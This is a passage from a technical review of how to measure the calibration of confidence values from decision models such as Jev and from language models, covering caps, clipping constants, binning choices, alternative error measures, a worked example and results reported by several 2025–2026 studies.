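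Sun and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a rate of type errors also report the share of decisions that change when the names are swapped. Measuring this share requires no labels and only two more runs per question. Tang and Zheng included a test of this kind in their checklist for evaluating typed decision models, and found that only one of the 27 papers it applied to had run one.

### Caps and floors inside the range

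Some developers set a narrower limit, such as a cap that lowers every confidence above 0.95 to 0.95. Capping a confidence of 0.99 raises the Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.0025 if the answer is right and lowers it from 0.9801 to 0.9025 if the answer is wrong. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues, the cap can't lower the score in both cases, because 0.99 is already a coherent forecast.

Whether this pays depends on how often the answers are right. If the true rate is q, stating c adds (c − q)² to the expected Brier score:

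| True rate of answers at 0.99 | Added score without the cap | Added score with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0081 | 0.0025 |
| 0.97 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.0016 |

A cap that lowers a stated confidence of 0.99 to 0.95 improves the expected Brier score when the true rate is below 0.97, the midpoint between the two values, and worsens it when the true rate is above 0.97. Under the logarithmic score, the break-even rate is slightly higher, about 0.975. Similarly, a floor that raises 0.01 to 0.05 improves the expected Brier score only if the true rate is above 0.03.

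A cap is most useful when nobody knows the true rate. Suppose a developer moves a model to a new kind of ticket and thinks its answers at 0.99 are right either 90% or 99% of the time, with both rates equally likely. The expected addition to the score is 0.0041 without the cap and 0.0021 with it. The cap also limits the logarithmic score of a wrong answer to 3.0, compared with 4.6 at 0.99. However, software can no longer identify the answers that deserve 0.99, so if it forwards only tickets with a confidence of at least 0.97, it will forward none.

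Errors in the labels can make a cap look better than it is. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that clamped probabilities can then get a better logarithmic score than the true ones. Suppose a system is right 99.5% of the time, but the supervisor who checks its answers records the wrong result in 2% of cases. The system will then be recorded as right 97.5% of the time. Against these records, the true probability, 0.995, has an expected score of 0.136, while 0.975 has 0.116 (lower is better). Label errors on this scale are realistic, as Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated method of settling forecasting questions.

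A cap can also improve the calibration error by discarding information. Consider 1,000 answers. A system gives 500 of them a confidence of 0.99, and all of these are right. It gives the other 500 a confidence of 0.96, and 450 of these are right. After a cap at 0.95, all 1,000 have the same confidence, and 950 are right:

| Measure | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.035 | 0 |
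| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.0469 | 0.0475 |

The calibration error falls to zero because the cap merges a slightly underconfident group with an overconfident one. Before the cap, a reviewer could have found all 50 errors by checking the 500 answers at 0.96, but the cap gives those answers the same confidence as the rest.

Paleka and colleagues use the election of a pope to show that the less useful of two forecasts can be the better calibrated one. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one of them will become pope. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. These chances are too low for the favorites, one in five of whom wins, and too high for the rest, none of whom win. The second forecaster has the worse calibration error, about 0.01 compared with 0, but the better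 Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

Rounding can hide miscalibration in the same way. In an example based on one of Kato's, a model gives a probability of 0.499 to events that always happen and 0.501 to an equal number of events that never happen. Its calibration error is 0.501. If the probabilities are rounded to two decimals, they all become 0.50, and the calibration error falls to zero because half of the events happen.

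### Exact 0 and 1

The logarithmic score is infinite for a wrong answer given with a confidence of exactly 1. Predd and colleagues show that no strictly proper score can be infinite for a wrong answer given with lower confidence. If the score were infinite for a wrong answer at 0.9, someone who believed an answer had a 90% chance of being right would expect an infinite score for saying so, and would do better to state a different confidence.

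Evaluators usually avoid the infinity by clipping, which replaces 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε for some small constant ε. The choice of constant can determine the result. For the 728 Portuguese answers at 1.00 that Brom and Weigang checked, four of them wrong, the average logarithmic score depends heavily on ε:

| Constant ε | Score of a wrong answer at 1.00 | Average over the 728 answers |
|---|---|---|
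| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.035 |
| 0.005 | 5.3 | 0.034 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.076 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.190 |

The clipping constant can decide which of two systems ranks first. A second system that gave the same 728 answers with a confidence of 0.97 each would have an average score of 0.050 whatever the constant. Jev scores better than this system if the evaluator clips at 0.01 and worse at 10⁻⁶. Evaluators should therefore state the constant whenever they report a logarithmic score. For confidence values rounded to two decimals, 0.005 (half a rounding step) is a sensible choice. The Brier score needs no clipping.

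How much the constant matters also depends on the type of question. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) clipped Jev's probabilities at 10⁻⁶ before converting them to log-odds. Its questions were yes/no, and only two of Jev's 2.4 million answers were exactly 1.00 and none were 0, so a different constant would have changed very little. On Brom and Weigang's five-option questions, Jev put exactly 1.00 on one option about three quarters of the time, which left 0 for the other four.

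### The two-decimal grid and rare events

The 2.4 million answers came from police accounts of road crashes in Texas. Rafe and Das asked Jev whether each of 150,000 randomly chosen accounts mentioned particular circumstances, such as a medical emergency. Jev gives probabilities to two decimal places, and the lowest is 0.01, so their average can't be below 0.01 however rare the event is.

If an event occurs at a rate ρ below 0.01, it follows that

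calibration error ≥ 0.01 − ρ.

This is because the average gap between the probabilities and the observed rates can't be smaller than the gap between their averages. In the coded fields of the crash reports, the rarest circumstance that Rafe and Das could compare had a rate of 0.43%, so its calibration error, measured against those fields, must be at least 0.0057. A better model with the same output grid would have the same limit. If the grid included 0, the model could be calibrated, but only by giving 0 to at least 57% of the accounts.

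An error of 0.0057 is larger than the rate itself, which is 0.43%. Texas produces about 557,600 usable crash accounts a year. An agency that added up Jev's probabilities would estimate at least 5,576 cases of this circumstance, compared with about 2,400 at the 0.43% rate. For mentions of pregnancy, accounts given the minimum probability of 0.01 contributed 80% of the average probability, so the average mostly reflected the grid.

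The limit may be less severe than it appears from the coded fields, because police officers often leave them blank and some circumstances are probably more common than recorded. For events that really are rarer than 1%, a vendor could return four decimals with a minimum of 0.0001, so that the limit would apply only to events rarer than one in 10,000. Customers can't recover the missing decimals. They can replace 0.01 with a lower value that matches their own records, but an account with a true probability of 0.009 and one with 0.0001 will still get the same number.

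## Measuring calibration step by step

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most current benchmarks already supply the confidence value and judgment of correctness that a calibration test needs for each case. Yet they found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The calculation takes only a few lines of code. Most mistakes happen earlier, when the evaluator decides what counts as right, which cases to test and what to do with responses that contain no usable number.

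### Choosing the judge and the cases

The evaluator starts by fixing the event and its judge, such as the supervisor who reads each closed ticket.

The way answers are graded can greatly change the measured calibration. Kim and Kang graded the same short answers under two rules. The lenient rule accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or formed part of one, while the strict rule required an exact match. Over 15 combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy was 0.493 under the lenient rule and 0.387 under the strict one. A mean confidence of 0.60 would be 0.11 too high under the lenient rule and 0.21 too high under the strict one.

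If a language model grades the answers, someone should check a sample of its grades. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model grade every answer in their tests of reasoning models and checked 700 of its grades by hand.

The evaluator then draws cases like those the system will handle, ideally a random sample of recent tickets. The sample should leave out any ticket used to train the model, write its prompt or set a threshold. It also has to be large enough, since measuring the accuracy of answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 such answers.

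Low-confidence tickets may be rare in a random sample, so an evaluator may want to add more. The accuracy at each level remains valid, but the evaluator then needs to weight each level by its share of real traffic when computing averages.

For every case, the evaluator records the full response, including refusals and malformed replies, along with the model version and the rule for extracting the probability. When a response lacked the label "Probability:", Kim and Kang's program took the first number between 0 and 1. This happened in 331 of 19,604 cases. They repeated the main comparison without these cases and got nearly the same result.

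### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 tickets, and the system gives each one of three confidence values:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0 |
| All (mean 0.87) | 1,000 | 810 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.06 |

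A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. In this example, the point for 0.60 is on the diagonal, and the points for 0.80 and 0.95 are below it, which indicates overconfidence. The plot is worth looking at before computing a summary, because a single number can't show which confidence levels are miscalibrated.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

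ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

With one bin for each value, this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06. The result equals the difference between overall mean confidence and overall accuracy because the system is not underconfident at any level.

For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025 and each wrong one 0.9025, so the 600 answers add 55.5 to the sum. The answers at 0.80 add 66 and those at 0.60 add 24. The sum is 145.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.1455.

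Splitting this score into parts makes it easier to interpret. Giving every ticket a confidence of 0.81, the overall accuracy, would score 0.1539. Separating tickets with different accuracies lowers the system's score by 0.0129, and misstating those accuracies raises it by 0.0045. Statisticians call the first amount resolution and the second reliability, so a lower reliability term is better. Correcting the three confidence values would lower the score only to 0.1410, so most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty that the system can't resolve.

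To measure discrimination, the evaluator pairs each of the 810 right answers with each of the 190 wrong ones, which gives 153,900 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 78,600 pairs, and the two are tied in 53,700. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.685, which indicates weak discrimination.

All these figures would change with another sample of tickets, and a bootstrap estimates by how much. A program draws 1,000 tickets from the original 1,000 with replacement, recomputes the measures, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. In this example, the interval is about 0.13 to 0.16 for the Brier score and about 0.04 to 0.09 for ECE. To compare two systems, the program should use the same redrawn tickets for both and compute an interval for the difference.

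The bootstrap must resample independent units. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions in several languages and with the options in several orders. Grimbly resampled whole questions, because treating responses to the same question as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

### Missing and out-of-range values

Suppose the same test had produced 100 more responses without a valid confidence. In 60 of them the number is above 1, and in 40 there is no number. The answer is right in 18 of the 60 and in 12 of the 40. The evaluator now has several possible reports:

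| Treatment of the 100 responses | Cases | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1,000 | 0.810 | 0.870 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| Clamp the 60 to 1, drop the 40 | 1,060 | 0.781 | 0.877 | 0.096 | 0.177 |
| Clamp the 60 to 1, set the 40 to 0 | 1,100 | 0.764 | 0.845 | 0.104 | 0.181 |
| Set all 100 to 0 | 1,100 | 0.764 | 0.791 | 0.082 | 0.160 |
| Set all 100 to 0 and count them as wrong | 1,100 | 0.736 | 0.791 | 0.055 | 0.132 |

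The last treatment gives the lowest accuracy but the best ECE and Brier score. It counts each failure as a wrong answer that the system predicted perfectly, so a system could improve its calibration results by failing more often. An evaluator who wants to count failures as errors should include them in the accuracy but exclude them from the calibration measures.

Dropping the failures can also make a system look better calibrated than it is, because failures are rarely a random sample. In Kim and Kang's tests, the lowest share of usable responses was 89.8%, for one model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its long answers often reached the length limit before the model had written a probability. Xi and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B stated a usable confidence in 98% of its responses on one set of trivia questions but in only 72% on a harder set. They computed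 calibration from the usable responses and reported the usable share, called coverage, beside it. The benchmark *InteractComp* (2025), which tests search agents on ambiguous queries, also discards invalid confidence values before computing ECE.

How often confidence values fall outside the range depends partly on the scale in the prompt. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for an integer confidence on different scales. On a scale from 0 to 100, no response fell outside the range by more than 5% of its width. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of responses did.

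A calibration test should handle invalid confidence values the same way the deployed program will. Suppose 100 of a support desk's 1,100 responses lack a valid confidence, and 30 of those 100 have the right answer. If the desk sends such tickets to a person, it should measure calibration on the other 1,000 responses and report both counts alongside the result. If the program clamps out-of-range values, the test should too, because people will act on the clamped values.

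When systems or signals are compared, each may fail to produce a confidence value on different cases. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compared their signals on the same 842 questions, although they had verbalized confidence for 1,166 test cases, an internal signal for 2,400, and agreement among repeated answers for 2,451. Matching the cases makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for the cases left out.

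### How bins distort the result

ECE depends on the choice of bins because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. Suppose 80 of the 100 answers at 0.60 in the worked example had been right, so that the system was underconfident there. With ten equal bins, the three confidence values fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.08. With two bins, split at 0.5, all three values fall in the upper bin, where accuracy is 0.83 and mean confidence is 0.87, so ECE for the same answers is 0.04.

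Merging bins never raises ECE, so an evaluator can lower a system's reported error by using fewer bins. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, so each bin's accuracy varies more by chance. ECE counts these chance deviations as miscalibration, whether accuracy is above or below the stated confidence. For example, if a perfectly calibrated system gives ten answers a confidence of 0.8, their observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by 0.097 on average, so a test with ten such answers per bin will show an ECE of about 0.10. The average difference falls to 0.03 with 100 answers and 0.01 with 1,000.

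Several methods limit this bias. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction to the confidence values on one part of the data, then estimates calibration error by measuring how much the correction helps on another part. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so chance tends to make the system look better calibrated. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which keeps increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. A break in this rise is probably due to noise.

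The top probability among K options is never below 1/K, so some bins may always be empty. With two options, five of ten equal bins between 0 and 1 contain nothing. Empty bins add no error, but the ten-bin ECE is then effectively a five-bin one. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids nearly empty bins on four-option questions by putting the same number of answers in each bin. It sets the number of bins for n answers by Sturges' rule, log₂ n + 1 rounded up, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers.

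Equal-sized bins work less well for verbalized confidence because language models use few values. In Dai and Wang's tests on a 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. If 600 answers share the value 0.95, bins of 100 split them arbitrarily into six groups, which adds noise but no information. It is better to give each common value its own bin, as in the worked example.

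The number of bins sometimes makes little difference. For agreement among repeated answers, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.068 with ten bins and 0.070 with fifteen. A report should still state the bins used and check that the conclusion holds with different ones.

### Measures without fixed bins

A small change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE. The earlier model gave 0.499 to events that always happen and 0.501 to an equal number that never do. Rounding both values to 0.50 cut its ECE from 0.501 to zero.

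Smooth calibration error avoids this jump. It weights each answer's error, the outcome a minus the confidence c, by a function w of the confidence:

smooth calibration error = the largest possible average of w(c) × (a − c).

The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and w may not change faster than c does. Answers with confidence 0.499 and 0.501 therefore get almost the same weight, so their opposite errors nearly cancel and the result for this model is 0.0005. In the worked example, all the errors have the same sign, so a weight of −1 for every answer gives 0.06, the same as ECE.

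Smooth calibration error bounds how far the confidence values are from being calibrated. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) defines this distance as the smallest average change that would make the values perfectly calibrated. For the model above, this distance is 0.001. If s is the smooth calibration error, the distance is always between s and 4√(2s). ECE gives no such guarantee, since it can be 0.501 when the distance is 0.001.

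Whether 0.0005 is the right score depends on how people use the confidence values. A program that accepts everything at or above 0.50 would make the wrong decision for all of these events, although the model is very close to calibrated. A measure that barely changes when confidence shifts slightly can't show whether decisions at a sharp cut-off are correct, so a system whose confidence values are compared with a cut-off also needs a test of those decisions.

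SmoothECE is a related measure that averages the errors with a bell-shaped weight around each confidence value. The weight's width can be set automatically, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05. This makes the results comparable with ordinary ECE in bins of that width but slightly weakens the theoretical guarantee.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid choosing any width. They sort the answers by confidence, multiply each answer's error by the next answer's error, add up the products and divide by the number of answers. They call the result rankECE.

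For two neighbours that both have a confidence of about 0.95, the product of their errors is 0.0025 if both are right, −0.0475 if one is right and 0.9025 if both are wrong. If such answers are right 95% of the time, the average product is 0. If they are right 90% of the time, it is 0.0025, the square of the 0.05 gap between confidence and accuracy. So rankECE estimates the average squared gap, which is 0.0045 in the worked example.

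Chatterjee and Barber prove that, on average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and is zero only for a calibrated system. It can still be far too low if the gap swings up and down rapidly as confidence rises. Every estimator has this problem to some extent, because a continuous confidence almost never takes the same value twice, so the evaluator has to estimate accuracy at a given value from cases with nearby values. When confidence values near 0.5 are possible, any method's average estimate can be off by about 0.125 for some system, however many cases the evaluator collects.

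The method also needs a lot of data. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 answers distinct confidence values close to 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, in the proportions of the worked example, chance alone moves its rankECE by about 0.004, according to Chatterjee and Barber's variance formula. That is nearly as much as the 0.0045 that the evaluator would be looking for. For a test of this size, a simple table that groups the worked example's answers by confidence level is more sensitive, and it clearly shows that 0.95 is too high.

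### Calibration by group

Errors in different groups can cancel just like errors within a bin, as happened with the English and Portuguese tickets that shared a confidence of 0.97. Tang and Zheng cite a real case from a study that used Jev to detect failures of AI alignment. ECE was 0.047 across all benchmarks combined, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. Jev's average probability did not match the failure rate in each benchmark, and the mismatches partly cancelled when the researchers pooled the data.

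Repeating the test for each group brings back the small-sample bias. If a desk has 5,000 English tickets and 200 Portuguese ones, the Portuguese ECE will tend to be higher even if the system is perfectly calibrated in both languages. Evaluators can compare random samples of equal size, or use mean confidence minus accuracy. The signed difference doesn't have this bias, but it misses errors that cancel out within a group. If evaluators check 20 groups, about one of the 95% intervals will indicate a problem by chance, so a surprising result needs to be confirmed on new tickets.

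Differences in discrimination are harder to interpret because the cases may be more difficult in one group. Grimbly studied this with questions in English and 16 African languages. On AfriMMLU, which consists of school and university questions that professionals translated from English, the token probabilities of seven open models had an average AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

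Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, until English accuracy was as low as the African accuracy. The gap almost disappeared, because confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard English questions. As a control, Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched. Random removal should leave AUROC unchanged, so the smaller gap had to come from which questions remained.

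Although that result seems to point to difficulty alone, most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared the languages on questions of equal difficulty in English. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, so the same question may be harder for a model in Yoruba than in English. We therefore can't tell from the data whether weaker confidence or harder questions caused the gap. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and one adjusted for difficulty. For a desk that uses one threshold for all languages, the raw gap is the one that matters, since its Portuguese customers get the poorer ranking whatever the cause.

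### The same answers, measured differently

Kim and Kang tested how much the measuring procedure affects a comparison of two confidence signals. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Ministral families, and four question sets covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

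Each model wrote an answer and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the judgment of correctness fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after three different texts. The bare context contained only the question and the word "Answer:". Another version put "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply. The original context was the full prompt that had produced the answer and also asked for a probability.

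| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The choice between the bare and original contexts matters even though the average ECE of the token probability is almost the same in both, because the errors go in opposite directions. The mean token probability was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and above it in all 20 in the original context.

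In the bare context, the absolute difference between the ECE of the stated probability and that of the token probability averaged .304 across the 20 combinations. Switching to the original context changed this gap by .287. For AUROC, the gap was .145 and the change was .189. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations for ECE and in 17 for AUROC.

As a result, on each measure, the better signal changed in eight of the 20 combinations with intervals that supported both verdicts. For ECE, the outcome depended on accuracy. The model's higher token probabilities in the original context were better calibrated in eight of the ten combinations where it was right more than half the time, and in none where it was right less than half the time.

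Adding an instruction to give only a short guess produced most of the shift in AUROC, while moving "Answer:" into the reply had little effect. The instruction did not mention confidence, so a report that says only "we did not ask for confidence" omits an instruction that affected the result.

Other choices had smaller effects on the ECE gap. In the bare context, switching to the strict rule for correctness moved the gap by .181, and combining the token probabilities differently moved it by .054. Binning mattered least in this study, although it gets the most attention in the literature. Using other estimators in place of ten-bin ECE moved the gap by at most .027, and the winner changed in the same number of combinations with anything from 5 to 50 bins.

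The stated probability also had weaknesses. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer for a model to rate, the probability was .114 higher on average for the dataset's standard form of an accepted answer than for another accepted form of the same answer. It was only .056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

The context effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it was weaker in models without instruction training. The study covered only short English answers from open models that did not reason before answering. Within those limits, the results support measuring token probability under the exact prompt that the deployed system uses and publishing that prompt in full. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from twelve published studies that compare the two signals and found that only 11 stated the context completely.

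### A checklist and how papers score on it

Tang and Zheng turned the faults they found in the early research on typed decision models into a checklist of 14 items. Three concern calibration directly, and three others affect how far a reader can trust a calibration result. They scored the 27 papers that evaluate a model, leaving out items that they could not judge reliably from the text:

| What a paper should report | Papers that did |
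|---|---|
| A calibration measure, if it uses the probabilities for decisions or calls them calibrated | 13 of 17, 1 unclear |
| Accuracy among the answers with the highest confidence, for each task | not scored |
| Confidence thresholds fitted on separate data or fixed in advance | 7 of 7, 3 unclear |
| Intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| Whether individual decisions hold up when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26, 1 unclear |
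| Exact model version and date of the run | not scored |

These counts make practice look somewhat better than it is. A paper satisfied the first item by reporting any calibration measure, even without intervals or a breakdown by group. It could satisfy the item on intervals by reporting an interval for its accuracy but not for its ECE. The perfect score for thresholds excludes the three unclear papers, and would fall to 7 of 10 if none of them had used separate data. All the papers also appeared within nine days of Jev's release, so they may not reflect how researchers work with more time.

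Accuracy at the highest confidence is the easiest item to add, since it needs no bins or extra data. In the worked example it is 540 out of 600. A desk that forwards only tickets at 0.95 would misroute 10% of them, twice the 5% implied by that confidence. An overall ECE of 0.06 would not reveal this.

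## What tests of current systems have found

On most public multiple-choice datasets, Jev's probabilities are close to its accuracy. They are less reliable on yes/no questions and can be far off on tasks unlike those datasets. Results for language models vary even more, partly because some testers read the probabilities of the answer tokens while others ask the model for a number.

### Jev on public datasets

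The largest test comes from Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They sent 346,009 requests drawn from 37 public datasets to Jev 1.13.0 for less than $10. For each dataset they wrote one question template, tried it on 20 examples and then kept it fixed.

On 22 of the datasets, Jev had to choose one option from a list. The expected calibration error (ECE) for all 279,925 of these answers together was 0.028, though three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers. The median ECE per dataset was also 0.028, but the mean was 0.061 because a few datasets had much larger errors.

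Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and most overconfident on those where it was often wrong. On science exam questions, it was right 98.8% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005. When labeling short texts with one of six emotions, it was right 58.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.279.

Deußer and colleagues also sent the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities that the models assigned to the option codes. Averaged over the 33 datasets with a multiple-choice or yes/no question, the ECE was 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. An ordinary language model can therefore be about as well calibrated as Jev if the tester reads its probabilities directly, but this method doesn't guarantee good calibration. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemma's top probability averaged 93.6%, while its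 accuracy was 72.8%.

Good results on public datasets may partly reflect memorization. On MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, Jev scored higher on calculation-heavy subjects than on the others (94.3% against 91.3%), while Qwen scored lower on them (74.7% against 83.0%). Jev's result is odd because it writes out no working and its maker lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Deußer and colleagues consider it most plausible that Jev saw MMLU questions in training. A model can be confident and right about a question it has memorized, so Jev's low ECE on MMLU (0.025) may not carry over to new questions.

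Jev's confidence was much less useful in some games that require a sequence of decisions. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a slippery grid and may slide sideways into a hole. Jev picked a best move in 29.9% of decisions, and its average top probability was 0.70 when it was right and 0.69 when it was wrong. In Blackjack, where the best action follows from the visible cards, its confidence was informative but too low. Decisions with a top probability below 0.6 were right 72.7% of the time, and those at 0.9 or above were right 99.9%.

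Some of the early studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed also found that confidence values were unreliable on harder tasks. When Jev called the wrong software tool, its confidence still averaged 0.778. When it graded texts against a rubric with several levels, its confidence separated right grades from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70.

### Questions with computed answers

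*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error, underconfidence, in Jev 1.13.0, the version that Deußer and colleagues tested. The questions were freshly generated by programs that write support tickets, phishing emails, log entries and other texts, and compute the right answers from explicit rules. A ticket's priority, for example, follows from a three-part rule included in the question. Jev was underconfident on every question in the main calibration test, and in each case making its probabilities more extreme brought them closer to the outcomes.

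Sharma and colleagues compared each expected calibration error (ECE) with the ECE that a perfectly calibrated system would show by chance. To estimate the chance value, they kept the system's own confidence values, randomly marked each answer right or wrong using its stated probability of being right, and averaged the ECE over 200 such draws. Almost every combination of model and question had a larger ECE than this average, often several times larger.

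The direction of the error depended on the model. Kev, a family of open decision models built on Qwen3.5, was underconfident like Jev. Laya was mostly overconfident on the kinds of question it answered badly. The direction could also vary between questions for the same model, as Jev was overconfident when classifying the intent behind requests to an AI system.

Jev was underconfident on average but overconfident when a ticket lacked necessary information. In one variant, Sharma and colleagues removed the line that gave the customer's service tier, so that two priority levels fitted the ticket equally well. Neither level then justified a probability much above 0.5, but Jev's top probability averaged 0.89. The Kev models split their probability between the two levels.

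The missing tier line is a simple case in which the tester knows the correct probability, not just the correct answer. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) extends this to whole documents. It generates memos about peer review, covert transfers and credit risk from a process with known probabilities. If the process makes 30% of borrowers with certain traits default, a model that reads a memo about such a borrower and reports 0.45 is off by 0.15. The tester can measure that error without collecting hundreds of outcomes.

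The experiments in *ProbabilityBench* mainly examine methods of measuring calibration, including how the number of cases affects an estimate of calibration error. Its memos come from fixed templates, so a model that does well on them could still do badly on real loan files. The memos are best used alongside real data, where the true probabilities are unknown.

### Yes/no questions and base rates

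A model that judges one text at a time gets no direct information about the base rate, which is how often the answer is yes among all the texts. Jev's average probability of yes missed the actual rate in three sets of tests:

| Questions | Average probability of yes | Actual share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight datasets with single yes/no questions | 0.465 | 0.518 |
| Datasets with many labels per request | 0.209 | 0.041 |
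| Police accounts of crashes, judged by people | 0.048 | 0.027 |

The first two rows come from Deußer and colleagues. The error was largest when a request covered many labels, most of them rare. Jev assesses each label separately, so its probabilities don't reflect that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a text.

The ECE was 0.052 for the eight datasets together, but it again varied widely between them. It was 0.264 on clauses from German consumer contracts, where the task was to judge whether each clause was void, and 4.9% were. It was 0.236 on a set of 116 texts, some of which were prompt injections (text meant to take control of an AI system). Every text that Jev flagged in this set was an attack, but it flagged only half of the attacks. Its probabilities were too low, although they ranked attacks above harmless texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982.

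The crash figures come from the Texas study by Rafe and Das. Because the coded fields in crash reports are often incomplete, the researchers also had people read a sample of the written accounts without seeing Jev's answers. These readers made 2,416 judgments about what the accounts said. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's probabilities implied a prevalence of 4.8% in this comparison, while the readers' judgments implied 2.7%.

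The study also measured the calibration slope, which is how much the actual log-odds rise for each unit rise in the stated log-odds. The ideal slope is 1, and Jev's was 1.63, so if the stated odds for two accounts differ by a factor of 9, the actual odds differ by a factor of about 36. Jev's probabilities were therefore too close together, as well as too high on average.

Rafe and Das ran two frontier language models on the same accounts. Only one was calibrated as delivered, so they concluded that calibration depends on the individual model rather than on whether it is a decision model or a language model. Claude Fable 5.1 was also more accurate than Jev, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.967 against 0.908.

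*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that in the alignment-failure study, the pooled ECE was 0.047, but the median ECE on individual benchmarks was 0.168. Part of that median is noise, since a perfectly calibrated system would have scored 0.074 on the same benchmarks. But 24 of the 31 benchmarks had errors too large to attribute to chance. On the median benchmark, Jev's average probability differed from the actual failure rate by 0.125, although it separated failures from other cases well (a median AUROC of 0.905).

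The labels don't explain the error, because it also appeared on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels. A standard method couldn't recover the missing base rates from Jev's probabilities alone, and using it made the decisions worse. Someone has to label cases from each new source to find out how common failures are there.

### Open decision models

Delaunay compared seven open decision models on three sets of 300 cases: ordinary sentence pairs, the misleading sentence pairs of HANS, and artificial emergency-room notes. Each entry gives the ECE, with the accuracy in brackets:

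| Model | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs | Emergency notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (0.4 billion parameters) | 0.052 (0.960) | 0.178 (0.737) | 0.150 (0.490) |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.037 (0.867) | 0.189 (0.677) | 0.166 (0.620) |
| d1-3B | 0.071 (0.917) | 0.064 (0.943) | 0.134 (0.903) |
| Tev1-4B | 0.029 (0.933) | 0.030 (0.933) | 0.108 (0.980) |
| Nimble-9B | 0.024 (0.937) | 0.087 (0.893) | 0.090 (0.997) |
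| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.069 (0.883) | 0.075 (0.923) | 0.098 (0.973) |
| Clef-27B | 0.049 (0.923) | 0.025 (0.923) | 0.073 (1.000) |

With 300 cases per set, differences of two or three hundredths may be due to chance, but the failure of the two smallest models on misleading pairs is too large for chance to explain. They did reasonably well when the sentences merely shared words. But they were right only 16% to 21% of the time when the first sentence contained the second as a clause without implying it, as "If the doctor slept, the nurse left" contains "the doctor slept". Delaunay's sample includes 86 such pairs, and a sample with fewer would have given these models a better ECE.

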